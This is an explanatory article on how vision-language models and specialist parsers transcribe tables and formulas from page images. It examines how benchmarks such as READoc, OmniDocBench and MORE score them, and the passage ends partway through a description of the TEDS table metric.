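# Do vision-language models understand tables and formulas, and how should benchmarks separate these from reading text?

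## What tables and formulas ask of a model that running text does not

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. One common use is transcribing pictures of document pages so that a search engine, a database or another AI system can work with the contents. *READoc* (Li, Abulaiti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for turning PDF files into structured text, reported that general-purpose VLMs did poorly on tables and formulas, while the best of them read ordinary prose acceptably. VLMs have improved a great deal since then. Whether newer models still show this gap depends partly on how it is measured, because a poorly designed benchmark can give a model a high score on a page even if the model failed to capture the table.

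### From page image to text

Most VLMs have three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connecting module converts those lists into the form a language model works with, and the language model writes the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *mPLUG-DocOwl 1.5*, a document-reading model, on this plan. The encoder receives small square patches of the image, not characters, and turns each patch into a "visual token". With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels yields 96 rows of 96 patches, or 9,216 visual tokens, which Hu and colleagues judged too many for the language model to handle efficiently. They merged every four horizontal neighbours into one because text on a page mostly runs from left to right.

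Commercial models also limit how much detail reaches the language model. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, or 1,024 patches. Anthropic shrinks any image whose longer side exceeds 1,568 pixels (2,576 on its high-resolution tier) before a Claude model processes it, and also caps the number of patches. If 3,000 characters are spread evenly over 1,024 patches, each patch holds about three. The model has to work out from these patches both what the marks are and how they are arranged.

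### What document parsing produces

Document parsing converts a page image into machine-readable text that keeps the page's structure. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, count headings, reading order, tables and formulas as part of that structure. Optical character recognition (OCR), the older technology, mainly transcribes characters.

An invented page, say from a textbook of business mathematics, helps to make this concrete. It has 3,000 characters, nearly all of them prose, and 150 belong to this table:

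```
Year  |      Revenue
      |  North  |  South
2024  |   120   |    95
2025  |   135   |   102
```

"Year" spans two rows, and "Revenue" spans two columns. Further down, the page carries the quadratic formula:

$$x=\frac{-b\pm\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}$$

A parser would typically write the prose in Markdown, a light notation in which a number sign at the start of a line marks a heading. Markdown also has a table syntax, but as Hu and colleagues point out, it cannot express a cell that spans several rows or columns. HTML, the markup language of web pages, can express such cells, so the opening cell of the example table becomes `<td rowspan="2">Year</td>`. HTML tables are longer, though, because every cell needs an opening and a closing tag. Hu and colleagues avoided the extra length by adding their own span markers to Markdown, whereas Rangapur and colleagues trained their model to write tables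 in HTML. Formulas are written in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, where the quadratic formula is `x=\frac{-b\pm\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}`. Li and colleagues used LaTeX for tables too.

The example table takes about 200 characters in full HTML and about 125 in bare LaTeX, so 150 is a round figure between them.

### General models and specialist parsers

General models, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen-VL, are VLMs built for many tasks. Specialist parsers are systems built or trained mainly to convert documents. General models need instructions about the output format. *MORE* (2026), a multilingual parsing benchmark, prompted Qwen and Gemini models to return the main body of the page in Markdown, with tables in HTML, formulas in LaTeX and everything in reading order. It ran the specialist parsers with their default prompts.

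Specialist parsers come in two designs. End-to-end parsers convert the whole page image directly to markup, while multi-stage parsers first find the regions of the page and then read them one by one. MinerU2.5, for instance, analyses the layout on a reduced copy of the page and then reads each cropped region at high resolution, according to *Document Parsing Unveiled*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, since updated). A specialist can also start as a general model. Rangapur and colleagues made the specialist OCRia-1 by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, on 100,979 document pages.

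Studies disagree about whether general or specialist models handle structure better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues find general models flexible but prone to inventing or repeating text on dense pages, and conclude that specialists usually do better on tables, formulas and reading order. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) covers newer models, comparing 26 general ones with 19 end-to-end and 13 multi-stage parsers on clean, artificially degraded and photographed versions of the same pages. The general models had the highest average scores on formulas and tables, while the end-to-end parsers had the highest on text and reading order. These averages mix very small models with very large ones, so they are better evidence of the state of the field in 2026 than of any inherent advantage of a design.

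### Sequence and position

Running text is a sequence of characters, broken into lines only to fit the page. A paragraph means the same in a narrow column as in a wide one, and a model that transcribes the characters correctly and in order loses nothing except perhaps some emphasis.

The meaning of a table cell depends on both its row and its column. To interpret the 95 on the example page, a reader must follow its row left to 2024 and its column up to "South" and then "Revenue". Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) observe in *ParseBench*, a benchmark of business documents, that most software that uses tables treats each row as a record and names its values by the column headers. The first data row of the example is then a record in which Year is 2024, Revenue in the North is 120, and Revenue in the South is 95.

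Spanning cells make this fragile. The second header row has only two cells, although the table has three columns, because "Year" spans both header rows and fills the first column. Suppose a model writes every visible word and number correctly but omits the `rowspan="2"` on "Year". The rendered table then has "North" in the first column, above the years, and "South" in the second, above 120 and 135. Anyone who looks up the South's revenue for 2024 gets 120 instead of 95. Rangapur and colleagues warn specifically about this kind of error, in which a value under the wrong header leads to a wrong answer while the table still looks well formed.

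Layout also carries meaning in formulas, on a smaller scale. In the quadratic formula, the length of the fraction bar shows that $2a$ divides everything above it. A model that copies every symbol but places only the square root over $2a$ writes $x=-b\pm\frac{\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}$. For the equation $x^2-3x+2=0$, this gives 3.5 and 2.5 instead of the correct 2 and 1. Similarly, $b^2$ and $b_2$ contain the same characters and differ only in the height of the 2.

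A language model has to express all this as a single sequence of code. In LaTeX, the braces after `\frac` mark what goes above the bar and what goes below, and in HTML, the order of the cells and the span attributes define the grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this as a lasting difficulty, at least for formulas, because a formula is two-dimensional and hierarchical while the output is linear, and models that only learn to predict the next symbol often fail to capture the hierarchy.

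Pages also have structure on a larger scale. Headings form a hierarchy of chapters, sections and subsections, and a two-column page has an order in which a person would read it. Someone can still read the example table after cutting it out of the page, but they may have to compare a heading with others several pages away to decide whether it marks a section or a subsection. Li and colleagues therefore gave their systems whole documents to convert, and scored the tree of headings and the order of the text as separate items. A model can be good at tables and weaker at page-wide structure. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, the general model GLM-5.3-Flash had the best table score of all 58 models, 87 out of 100, but scored only 60 on reading order, 15 points behind the specialist TeleOCR.

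### Three senses of "understand"

When people ask whether a model understands a table, they may mean any of three abilities.

- **Copying the symbols.** The output contains "North", "South", 120, 95 and the rest, without misread digits.
- **Recovering the relations.** The output places 95 in the row for 2024 and under "South", and places $2a$ under the whole numerator.
- **Using the relations to answer questions.** Asked which region grew faster, the model finds that the North rose from 120 to 135 (12.5%) and the South from 95 to 102 (about 7.4%), and answers "North". Given $x^2-3x+2=0$ and the formula, it finds 2 and 1.

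Researchers made similar divisions long before VLMs. *A framework for information extraction from tables in biomedical literature* (2019) draws on Hurst's model, which splits tables into graphical, physical, functional, structural and semantic components. The paper groups earlier research into detecting tables, analysing their functions and structure, and understanding them, and it uses "understanding" only for work on the semantic component. By that usage, producing a flawless HTML copy of the example table would not count as understanding it.

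Most parsing benchmarks test whether a model can copy the contents and recover the relations, because the parser's output is a transcription. Question-answering benchmarks test whether it can use the table, and a VLM can attempt them straight from the image without writing the table out. *WildTableBench* (2026) contains 928 questions about 402 table images from the web. Only one of the 21 models tested answered more than half correctly, and most errors came from failing to locate or recognise the right cells. *CoReTab* (2026) has separate tests for table structure and table questions, and includes a breakdown of 100 wrong answers to the questions. In 72, the model had extracted the wrong cell contents, mostly because of small print in large tables or difficult layouts. Another 22 involved faulty arithmetic logic.

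One hundred errors are a small sample, and the CoReTab experiments used modest models. Even so, both results suggest that wrong answers often come from reading failures. A right answer is weaker evidence that the model read the whole table correctly, because a question about one cell of the example table only requires the model to find that cell and its headers. It could have misread the rest.

### Edit similarity, and how a lost table scores 95

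The simplest way to score a transcription is to compare it with a correct one, which is the benchmark's answer key. The edit distance between two strings, also known as the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Longer pages offer more room for errors, so benchmarks divide the distance by the length of the longer string. Edit similarity is one minus that fraction:

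$$\text{edit similarity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(T_g,T_p)}{\max(|T_g|,|T_p|)}$$

Here $T_g$ is the answer key, $T_p$ is the model's output, and the vertical bars mean length in characters. Identical strings score 1, and strings with nothing in common score 0. Benchmarks often multiply the result by 100. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting pages to HTML, measures a page's text error with the same fraction but doesn't subtract it from one.

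Now suppose that a model transcribes the prose and the formula on the example page without a single slip and leaves out the table. Its output has 2,850 characters. It takes 150 insertions to restore the missing ones, the longer string has 3,000 characters, and the score is

$$1-\frac{150}{3000}=0.95,$$

or 95 out of 100. A model that kept the table and misread one character in every twenty across the page would also score 95. One output lacks all the revenue figures and the other is full of typos, and the number does not distinguish them.

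Like edit similarity, any score that averages over a long page can dilute a serious local error. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ParseBench-2*. On one page, the commercial parser Mistral OCR 4.1 produced a table of percentages that was not in the document, while LlamaParse reproduced the page correctly. An earlier metric, which averages many separate checks of the text, gave both outputs 98.6. The new metric, which the researchers designed to penalise serious errors, gave Mistral's output 58.7 and LlamaParse's 100. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, so this is not a neutral ranking of the two products, but the identical scores of 98.6 are a problem whichever parser made the mistake.

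The basic remedy is to divide the page into text blocks, headings, tables and formulas, and to score each kind separately. On the example page, the prose then scores 100 and the missing table scores 0, because all 150 of its characters are absent.

Even with separate scoring, edit similarity is a poor measure of structure. Suppose the model keeps the table but swaps the headings "North" and "South". The swap takes only four substitutions, so the page as a whole scores 99.9 and the table by itself scores 97, although every revenue figure now belongs to the wrong region. Edit similarity also counts every character equally. In an example from Doulcet and colleagues, most people would agree that writing 1,250 as 1,350 is a real error and writing it as 1250 is harmless, yet each change is one edit. Tables and formulas therefore have their own measures, chiefly TEDS, which compares two tables as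 trees of rows and cells, and CDM, which renders two formulas as images and matches their symbols.

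## The READoc benchmark and the gap it reported

READoc scores text, headings, tables and formulas separately, over whole documents. Li and colleagues posted it in 2024 with 2,233 documents. The final version, published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025, has 3,576. Every system must convert a complete PDF file to Markdown, with the tables and formulas in LaTeX.

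### Documents and answer keys

The documents include 1,009 scientific papers from the preprint archive arXiv, averaging just under 12 pages, and 1,224 README files, the introductory pages of software projects, from the code-sharing site GitHub. The rest, added for the final version, come from the research repository Zenodo and include several languages and file formats. Li and colleagues left out README files with tables or formulas, so the GitHub subset tests only text, headings and reading order.

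READoc's answer keys are in Markdown. README files already use that format, so Li and colleagues kept the originals as answer keys and generated the PDFs from them. For the arXiv papers, they used a program called LaTeXML to convert the LaTeX source into HTML, then converted the HTML into Markdown with a modified version of the process that Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues (2023) built to produce training data for Nougat. Nougat, a specialist parser for scientific papers, is also one of the systems READoc tests, and it was trained to write in much the same notation as the answer keys.

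### Standardising, splitting and scoring

The first of three steps puts every output into a common format by giving all formulas the same opening and closing marks, rewriting Markdown tables in LaTeX, and removing images and link addresses. The second step uses search patterns to split both the output and the answer key into headings, formulas, tables and the remaining plain text. The third step scores each kind of content in two ways.

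- **Plain text.** One score is edit similarity, after joining all the text of the document into one string. The other is an F1 score on vocabulary, which balances the share of the output's words that occur in the answer key against the share of the answer key's words that occur in the output. It ignores word order.
- **Headings.** READoc measures edit similarity on the joined headings and tree-edit similarity on the table of contents that they form.
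- **Formulas.** Both scores are edit similarity on joined LaTeX code, one for formulas inside a line of text ("embedded") and one for formulas on their own line ("isolated").
- **Tables.** One score is edit similarity on all the tables joined together. The other is TEDS, after pairing each table in the output with its best match in the answer key.
- **Reading order.** The program lists the $n$ items that the two texts share, counts the pairs that stand in the wrong order, $K_d$, and computes $1-\frac{2K_d}{n(n-1)}$. It does this once for blocks and once for words.

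The overall result is the plain average of these ten numbers.

Li and colleagues gave the VLMs one page image at a time and joined the outputs. For efficiency, they chose open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one lightweight commercial model, GPT-4o-mini.

### Results on scientific papers

The table gives the main scores on the arXiv subset from the first version of the benchmark, rounded to whole points out of 100.

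| System | Text: edit similarity | Text: vocabulary | Formulas: embedded | Formulas: isolated | Tables: edit similarity | Tables: TEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (OCR program) | 79 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinerU (multi-stage parser) | 84 | 85 | 63 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Pix2Text (multi-stage parser) | 86 | 84 | 43 | 37 | 54 | 47 |
| Nougat-base (end-to-end parser) | 88 | 92 | 76 | 79 | 54 | 52 |
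| GPT-4o-mini (general) | 79 | 84 | 42 | 42 | 48 | 40 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 (general) | 53 | 68 | 33 | 24 | 40 | 34 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 (general) | 59 | 71 | 17 | 18 | 28 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat (general) | 32 | 40 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B (general) | 28 | 37 | 18 | 12 | 24 | 16 |

Li and colleagues concluded that localised structured data such as tables and formulas is "relatively difficult" and that VLMs do poorly on it. They added that even Nougat-base, which was trained on arXiv papers, averaged only about 66 on the two tasks.

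Tesseract scored zero on tables and formulas because it writes plain characters without markup, so the splitting step finds no tables or formulas in its output, even if it read many of the digits correctly. MinerU probably scored zero on tables because it was tested before it had table recognition. The changelog of OpenDataLab's *MinerU* (2024) lists that feature as added on 9 August 2024, and the first version of READoc cites MinerU as accessed on 2 August. The final version gives an access date of April 2025, and there MinerU outscores GPT-4o-mini on tables.

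For most of the VLMs, the results don't show a weakness specific to structure. DeepSeek-VL and LLaVA scored about 30 in edit similarity on ordinary prose, and a model that garbles most of a paragraph is unlikely to fill in a table correctly. MiniCPM and InternVL did better on text but were still far behind the parsers. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly reads prose acceptably and does much worse on structure. Even its text score is modest, less than one point above Tesseract's in edit similarity.

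### Why 79 and 42 do not show a gap of 37 points

GPT-4o-mini scored 79 on text and 42 on formulas, both by edit similarity. The 37-point gap measures how much worse the model is at formulas only if a point means the same thing on both scores.

On formulas, a perfect transcription can score well below 100, because LaTeX has many ways to write the same thing. Blecher and colleagues list some of them, such as `\frac` and `\over` for fractions, and optional extra brackets. Suppose the answer key for the quadratic formula is

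`x=\frac{-b\pm\sqrt{b^2-4ac}}{2a}`

and a model writes

`x={-b\pm\sqrt{b^{2}-4ac}\over 2a}`

The two look the same on the page, but turning one string into the other takes 13 edits. The longer string has 33 characters, so the correct formula scores 61. The wrong version from the previous section, with only the square root over $2a$, takes 10 edits out of 32 characters and scores higher, at 69, even though it gives the wrong solutions. READoc's standardising rules don't remove the problem, because they change the marks around a formula but not the notation inside it.

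On the test set that Blecher and colleagues built with their own process, Nougat-base had an edit distance of 0.128 per character on mathematics and 0.058 on plain text. They had expected mathematics to score worse because of such ambiguities. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) found no correlation between edit distance on formula code and human ratings of the formulas. *Image Over Text* (2024) introduced CDM as a fairer measure that compares the rendered symbols.

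Tables have the opposite bias because much of a LaTeX table is markup. The example table from the previous section takes about 125 characters in bare LaTeX, and its four revenue figures account for only 11. A model that got the markup and headers right but invented all four figures would still score about 91.

Reading order is scored on yet another scale, on which randomly ordered items would get about 50 because about half of all pairs would be in the wrong order. Li and colleagues call reading order relatively easy because Tesseract scored 97 on it, but they are comparing it with tasks on which a useless output scores close to 0.

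A human transcription scored the same way would show how high a good output can get on each metric, but READoc doesn't include one.

### Comparing systems on the same metric

Comparing two systems on one metric is safer, because both are scored against the same answer key and with the same quirks. In the final version, GPT-4o-mini trailed MinerU most on formulas, by about 21 points on embedded formulas and 29 on isolated ones. It trailed by about 9 points on text (edit similarity) and by about 12 and 13 on the two table scores.

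Other comparisons are less consistent. GPT-4o-mini trailed Nougat-base by 9 points on text (edit similarity) and 7 on tables, but by 34 and 38 on formulas. Nougat's training on this notation probably explains some of that lead. Its training data may also have included some of the test papers, since Blecher and colleagues collected about 1.7 million arXiv articles. GPT-4o-mini trailed Pix2Text by about 6 points on text and 6 to 8 on tables, and was roughly level with it on formulas.

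Gaps in points still depend on how widely each metric spreads the systems out, a problem that rankings avoid. Among the 15 systems in the final version, GPT-4o-mini ranked seventh and sixth on the two text scores, sixth on both formula scores, and eighth and seventh on the two table scores. It therefore ranked about the same on text as on formulas and tables, although its formula rankings overstate how well it did because several other systems produced hardly any formulas.

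On the README files, which have no tables or formulas, GPT-4o-mini averaged 79.5, close to MinerU's 80.4, and had the highest vocabulary score of any system. This is consistent with tables and formulas lowering its score on the scientific papers. Multi-column layout is a less likely cause, since GPT-4o-mini's average fell by only 2 points from single-column to multi-column papers, while Nougat-base's fell by 6. However, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on tables than MinerU, Marker (another multi-stage parser) or Nougat on the Zenodo documents, which is evidence against tables being a cause.

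There is thus fairly good evidence of a weakness on formulas, at least compared with the strongest parsers of the time, but little evidence of a special weakness on tables.

### What else affected the scores

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini all the pages of a document at once, for documents of up to five pages. Headings improved. On the README files, the tree-edit similarity of the table of contents rose from 45 to 68, presumably because the model could compare headings across pages. On the arXiv papers, however, the edit similarity of its tables fell from 54.6 to 43.5, and its formula scores also fell. The tables were identical in both runs, so about 11 points depended on how many pages the model received together, though the experiment doesn't show why.

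The text generation settings may also have affected the results. Li and colleagues list a temperature of 0.7 for the VLMs, which lets a model sometimes pick a word or symbol other than the most likely one and can therefore cause copying errors. They also list a small repetition penalty. This could hurt tables more than prose, because LaTeX tables repeat the same few symbols in every row, but they did not test its effect.

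The answer keys also contain errors. Li and colleagues name this as one of the benchmark's two main limitations and say that filtering reduced the noise without removing it. Blecher and colleagues describe typical conversion faults: section titles that gain numbers absent from the PDF, leftover commands from unsupported LaTeX packages, and missing figures or tables. If the answer key lacks a table that is on the page, a system that transcribes the table loses points. The other main limitation Li and colleagues name is that the standardising step doesn't cover every format a system might use.

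Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *MPDocBench-Parse*, a benchmark that also uses multi-page documents. They credit READoc with adding headings to the evaluation of PDF conversion, but point out that its answer keys contain only Markdown and don't record where each element is on the page or which paragraphs and tables continue across a page break. This makes a low table score hard to interpret, because the answer key gives no direct way to crop out the table and check whether the model failed to find it or failed to read it. Zhou and colleagues also count only three document domains in READoc, compared with 15 in their benchmark.

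Rerunning the test on newer models is harder than it should be. The dataset's download page, at version 0.1, provides the PDFs but not the full dataset, and Li and colleagues offer to score any outputs people send in.

The VLMs tested in READoc all date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them was a small, cheap model even then. READoc is therefore weak evidence of what general models could do at the time, and weaker evidence of what they can do now. Later sections cover more recent evidence.

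## Splitting a page into units and matching them to the answer key

To score text, tables and formulas separately, a benchmark needs a program that cuts the model's output into units and pairs each one with a unit of the answer key. If the program makes a mistake, the model loses points for something it may have read correctly. READoc avoids most of the pairing by joining all the text of a document into one string and all the formulas into other strings. OmniDocBench pairs the individual units on each page, and *MORE* and MPDocBench-Parse build on its method.

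### How OmniDocBench labels a page

Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024) built *OmniDocBench* from more than 200,000 PDF files. They used clustering to pick 6,000 pages that look different from one another, and kept 981 of them. These come from nine kinds of documents, including academic papers, newspapers, exam papers and handwritten notes.

The answer key for a page is a list of blocks, such as paragraphs, headings, tables and displayed formulas (those on a line of their own). Each block has a position on the page, a transcription and, in most cases, a place in the reading order. Formulas are in LaTeX, and tables are in both HTML and LaTeX. Labels inside the blocks mark lines of text and inline formulas, of which there are 4,009 across all pages. Links connect a caption to its table, or the two parts of a paragraph split by a column break.

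Other labels describe properties such as blurred scans, column layout or merged cells, so researchers can score a model on one kind of page or table. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general model, scored 60.8 on cropped tables with merged cells and 76.5 on those without.

Models drafted the labels and people corrected them. GPT-4o, which was also one of the systems tested, drafted the table labels. This may have biased some borderline labels towards its own output, but GPT-4o still scored lower on tables than MinerU on full English pages (72 against 79).

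### Cutting up the output

The model returns one Markdown file per page. The program deletes images, then searches for LaTeX tables, HTML tables, displayed formulas, Markdown tables and code blocks, in that order. This order keeps the searches from interfering with each other. For example, the program removes a formula inside an HTML table along with the table, before it searches for formulas. It treats whatever remains as text and splits it into paragraphs at blank lines.

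Some models write inline formulas in LaTeX and others in Unicode characters such as x², and search patterns can't reliably find the Unicode ones. OmniDocBench therefore converts the LaTeX ones to Unicode and scores all inline formulas as part of the paragraph text. Its formula score covers only displayed formulas, and a model that misreads $b^2$ as $b_2$ in the middle of a sentence loses one character's worth of the text score.

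Running headers, footers, page numbers, page footnotes and captions are matched to the answer key but don't count towards any score, because models handle them too differently for a fair comparison. For example, some models put the caption inside the table. These elements are still matched so that a page number in the output isn't treated as a stray paragraph. However, a model can drop a caption such as "Revenue in thousands of dollars" without losing a point, even though readers need it to interpret the table correctly.

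### Pairing the units

Version 1.0 of the benchmark uses Adjacency Search Match. It computes the edit distance between every unit in the output and every unit in the answer key, and accepts the pairs that are similar enough. For the remaining units, it checks whether one string is roughly contained in another. If so, it joins neighbouring paragraphs as long as this improves the match.

Suppose the answer key has a 600-character paragraph, and the model transcribes it perfectly but inserts a blank line after the first 400 characters. If the scorer doesn't join the two pieces, the best match for the paragraph is the 400-character piece, with an edit similarity of 0.67, and the other 200 characters go unmatched. Joining the pieces before matching raises the score to 1.

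OpenDataLab's *OmniDocBench* code repository also offers two simpler matching methods. One pairs paragraphs one to one without joining any. The other compares the whole page as a single string, so it cannot score reading order or particular kinds of block.

Version 1.0 could join paragraphs in both the output and the answer key, so the units depend partly on the model. Suppose the answer key has a paragraph of 50 characters followed by one of 950, and a model runs them together and garbles all of the short one. If the program joins the two paragraphs in the answer key, the single unit has 50 wrong characters out of 1,000 and scores 0.95. If it instead splits the output to match the answer key, the two units score 0 and 1, which average 0.5. A model that made the same mistake but kept the paragraphs apart would score 0.5 under either rule.

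Version 1.6, released in April 2026, resolves this by keeping the answer key fixed and searching only for the best way to divide the output, so all models are now scored against the same units. OpenDataLab calls the method Multi-Granularity Adaptive Matching and says it removes a bias in the matching.

The pages have changed as well. Version 1.5, from September 2025, added 374 pages, with a larger share containing formulas, and raised the resolution of the newspapers and handwritten notes from 72 to 200 dots per inch. Version 1.6 added another 296 pages, chosen for difficulties such as nested tables and dense formulas, bringing the total to 1,651. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. The older versions remain available for repeating tests.

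### Tables and formulas in an unexpected form

Suppose a model reads every figure in the example table of regional revenues correctly but types the rows as ordinary lines, such as "2024 120 95". It then gets no credit for the table, as happened to Tesseract in READoc, and its text score may also fall. In READoc, the stray lines would join the rest of the text, adding about 50 characters to some 2,800 and lowering the text score by a little under two points. A benchmark that pairs paragraphs one by one needs a rule for unmatched text, and if it ignores that text, the text score stays perfect.

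Zhou and colleagues found that this happens more often on newspapers, textbooks and handwritten pages. Tables in newspapers and textbooks often have no ruled lines, which makes them harder to recognise as tables. Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, scored 90 on tables in annual reports and 0 on tables in newspapers. The newspaper score probably comes from very few tables, since three models scored exactly 50.00 on newspapers.

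Models also make the opposite error and return multi-column text as a table, which OpenDataLab lists as a known cause of failed matches. This lowers the text score, because the paragraphs are missing.

A model that writes an inline formula in Unicode loses no points for it in OmniDocBench. READoc, which scores embedded formulas separately, counts the same output as a missing formula. Displayed formulas are riskier in OmniDocBench. If a model writes the quadratic formula on its own line as x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a, the scoring program treats it as a short paragraph. In version 1.0, the formula score took the full penalty. Version 1.5 eased the problem by allowing text and formulas to match each other, but OpenDataLab still names Unicode formulas as a cause of failed matches.

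**A table returned as an image.** A parser may crop out a difficult table and insert it as a picture. OmniDocBench and READoc delete images before scoring, so the table gets the same score as if the parser had left it out, although a person could still read the picture. MPDocBench-Parse also checks whether a parser finds the figures on each page, so the mistake can lower both the table score and the figure score. Its figure score is twice the number of correctly located figures, divided by the number the parser returned plus the number in the answer key. If a document has two figures, and the parser finds both but returns a table as a third, the figure score falls from 1 to 4/5.

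If a model splits the example table in two, closing it after the 2024 row and opening a new one for 2025, one-to-one pairing matches one piece with the whole table and leaves the other unmatched. The table score drops for a missing row, even though every cell is in the output. Joining neighbouring pieces, as the program does with paragraphs, is harder for tables because the second piece may lack headers or repeat them.

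### Tables that run over a page break

OmniDocBench scores one page at a time. A table that continues on the next page counts as two tables, and a model that leaves it in two pieces loses no points. The second piece may then have no column headers in the output.

MPDocBench-Parse tests models on 433 whole documents, with 3,246 pages in English and Chinese. Its annotators joined the pieces of broken tables and paragraphs in the answer key. The benchmark gives one score for tables in general and another for broken tables, and the two are far apart for most models. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, scored 81 on tables in general but 61 on broken ones.

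The loss grows with the number of pages a table covers. GLM-OCR, a specialist parser, scored 67 on tables that cover two pages, 53 on three and 32 on four, roughly as expected if the scoring program compares the best single piece with the whole table. Only PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5 did well, at 83 and 88, because both have a step that joins tables from neighbouring pages. The sample is small, with 118 links between table pieces in the whole benchmark, and few of the tables cover three or four pages.

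The broken-table score is also lenient. Zhou and colleagues point out that a system that joins the right pieces still scores fairly high even if it gets details wrong, such as failing to rejoin a cell split by the page break.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 had the best overall result in this benchmark. It also drafted the tables and formulas in the answer key, which people then corrected. Drafting them may have helped its score a little, but six other specialist parsers still beat it on tables in general.

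### Cropped regions and full pages

Because OmniDocBench records where each block is, researchers can also crop out a table or formula and give the model only that. The model then doesn't have to find the region, and the prompt often includes the region's type. On a full page, the model has to find every region, identify its type, order the regions and write them in a form the matching program can handle. Scores from the two methods can differ widely. Ouyang and colleagues measured a CDM score of 87 for GPT-4o on cropped formulas, but 73 on full English pages and 43 on full Chinese pages.

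*MORE* has the most detailed comparison of the two. Its researchers began with more than 20 million PDF files from the web, dropped those in Chinese and English, and took one random page from up to ten files in each remaining language. The result covers 149 languages on just over 1,200 pages, with 8,221 text blocks, 94 tables, 82 formulas, 73 code blocks and 104 tables of contents. The researchers tested eight models on cropped regions, then on full pages with OmniDocBench's matching method. These are the scores for text (edit similarity), formulas (CDM) and tables (TEDS), rounded to whole points:

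| Model | Text: cropped | Text: full page | Formulas: cropped | Formulas: full page | Tables: cropped | Tables: full page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanOCR (specialist) | 94 | 85 | 93 | 59 | 79 | 73 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (specialist) | 91 | 79 | 91 | 61 | 61 | 73 |
| dots.ocr (specialist) | 94 | 88 | 91 | 67 | 40 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-OCR (specialist) | 85 | 87 | 76 | 58 | 62 | 78 |
| MinerU2.5 (specialist) | 27 | 40 | 73 | 51 | 34 | 75 |
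| Gemini 3 (general) | 95 | 87 | 90 | 69 | 81 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (general) | 89 | 70 | 84 | 51 | 68 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (general) | 92 | 80 | 65 | 58 | 65 | 67 |

The full-page results don't support the researchers' claim that dots.ocr reads text well but fails at two-dimensional layout, which they call a "text-structure dichotomy". dots.ocr scored 94 on cropped text and 40 on cropped tables, but 78 on full-page tables, less than a point behind the leader. MinerU2.5 rose from 34 on cropped tables to 75 on full-page tables. The four models with the lowest scores on cropped tables had the four highest on full pages, so the researchers' statement that the model ranking stayed stable between the two tests is wrong for tables.

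Only 38 of the 149 languages have any tables, and dots.ocr scored exactly 0 in 16 of them. Those 16 languages contain 34 of the 94 tables, and it averaged about 62 on the other 60. A model that reads a table badly usually still gets some cells right, so this many zeros probably means that dots.ocr often output no table at all. A parser built for whole pages may not recognise a table shown on its own. The general models were less likely to make this error because their prompt told them to parse the table in the image into HTML, while the specialists ran with their default settings.

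For formulas, every model scored lower on full pages, which is the more familiar pattern. HunyuanOCR fell from 93 to 59. It can evidently read most of the formulas when they are shown on their own, so the loss must come from errors in finding them, in writing them in a form the program recognises, or in the matching itself.

The gap between a cropped and a full-page score thus depends on more than how well a model finds regions. A small crop can also give the model more image patches per character, which makes small print easier to read, and the matching program can add errors on full pages. Both scores are still useful, because the cropped score helps a developer tell whether a model can read a table at all, and the full-page score is closer to what a user will get. Cropped scores alone would make dots.ocr look unusable for tables, and full-page scores alone would make HunyuanOCR look poor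 at reading formulas. A benchmark should report both scores, along with the prompts, because the prompt determines how much help the model gets with a crop.

The samples in *MORE* are small for this purpose. Each of its 94 tables is worth about one point of the table score, and ten of them are in Waray, a language spoken in the Philippines. It has only one Welsh formula, on which DeepSeek-OCR scored 100 and MinerU2.5 scored 0.

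The overall scores also need caution. HunyuanOCR's fell from 92 on cropped regions to 76 on full pages. The 92 is the plain average of six scores, but the six full-page scores printed for HunyuanOCR average 84. Three of those six, for code, tables of contents and reading order, are also identical to the scores in the cropped test. The true fall may therefore be about 8 points rather than 16.

All the researchers work for Tencent, which leads the development of HunyuanOCR, and they disclose this in the paper. They used HunyuanOCR to help draft the answer key for the tables and took their prompts for the general models from it. Their commentary on the cropped results also favours it. They name PaddleOCR-VL as the runner-up with 88 points overall and credit HunyuanOCR with first place on tables, although Gemini 3 scored almost 92 overall and beat HunyuanOCR on tables. However, they published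 full-page results in which HunyuanOCR came fifth of eight, and a wish to favour it did not influence the order of the models on tables there.

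## Scoring tables

Edit similarity treats a table as a string of characters, so the example table of regional revenues still scored 97 out of 100 with the headings "North" and "South" swapped. READoc, OmniDocBench and MORE use tree-edit-distance similarity (TEDS), which compares rows and cells. *Image-based table recognition* (Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes, 2019) introduced TEDS.

### How TEDS works

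An HTML table is a tree with the table at the root, rows branching off the root, and cells branching off their rows. The example table has four rows and ten cells (two in each header row and three in each data row), so its tree has 15 nodes, including the root. Each cell node holds the cell's text and the number of rows and columns it spans.

A program finds the cheapest set of edits that turns the output's tree into the answer key's tree. The edits have these costs:

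- Inserting or deleting a node costs 1.
- Changing how many rows or columns a cell spans costs 1, whatever happens to its text.
- Changing only a cell's text costs between 0 and 1, namely one minus the edit similarity of the two texts.

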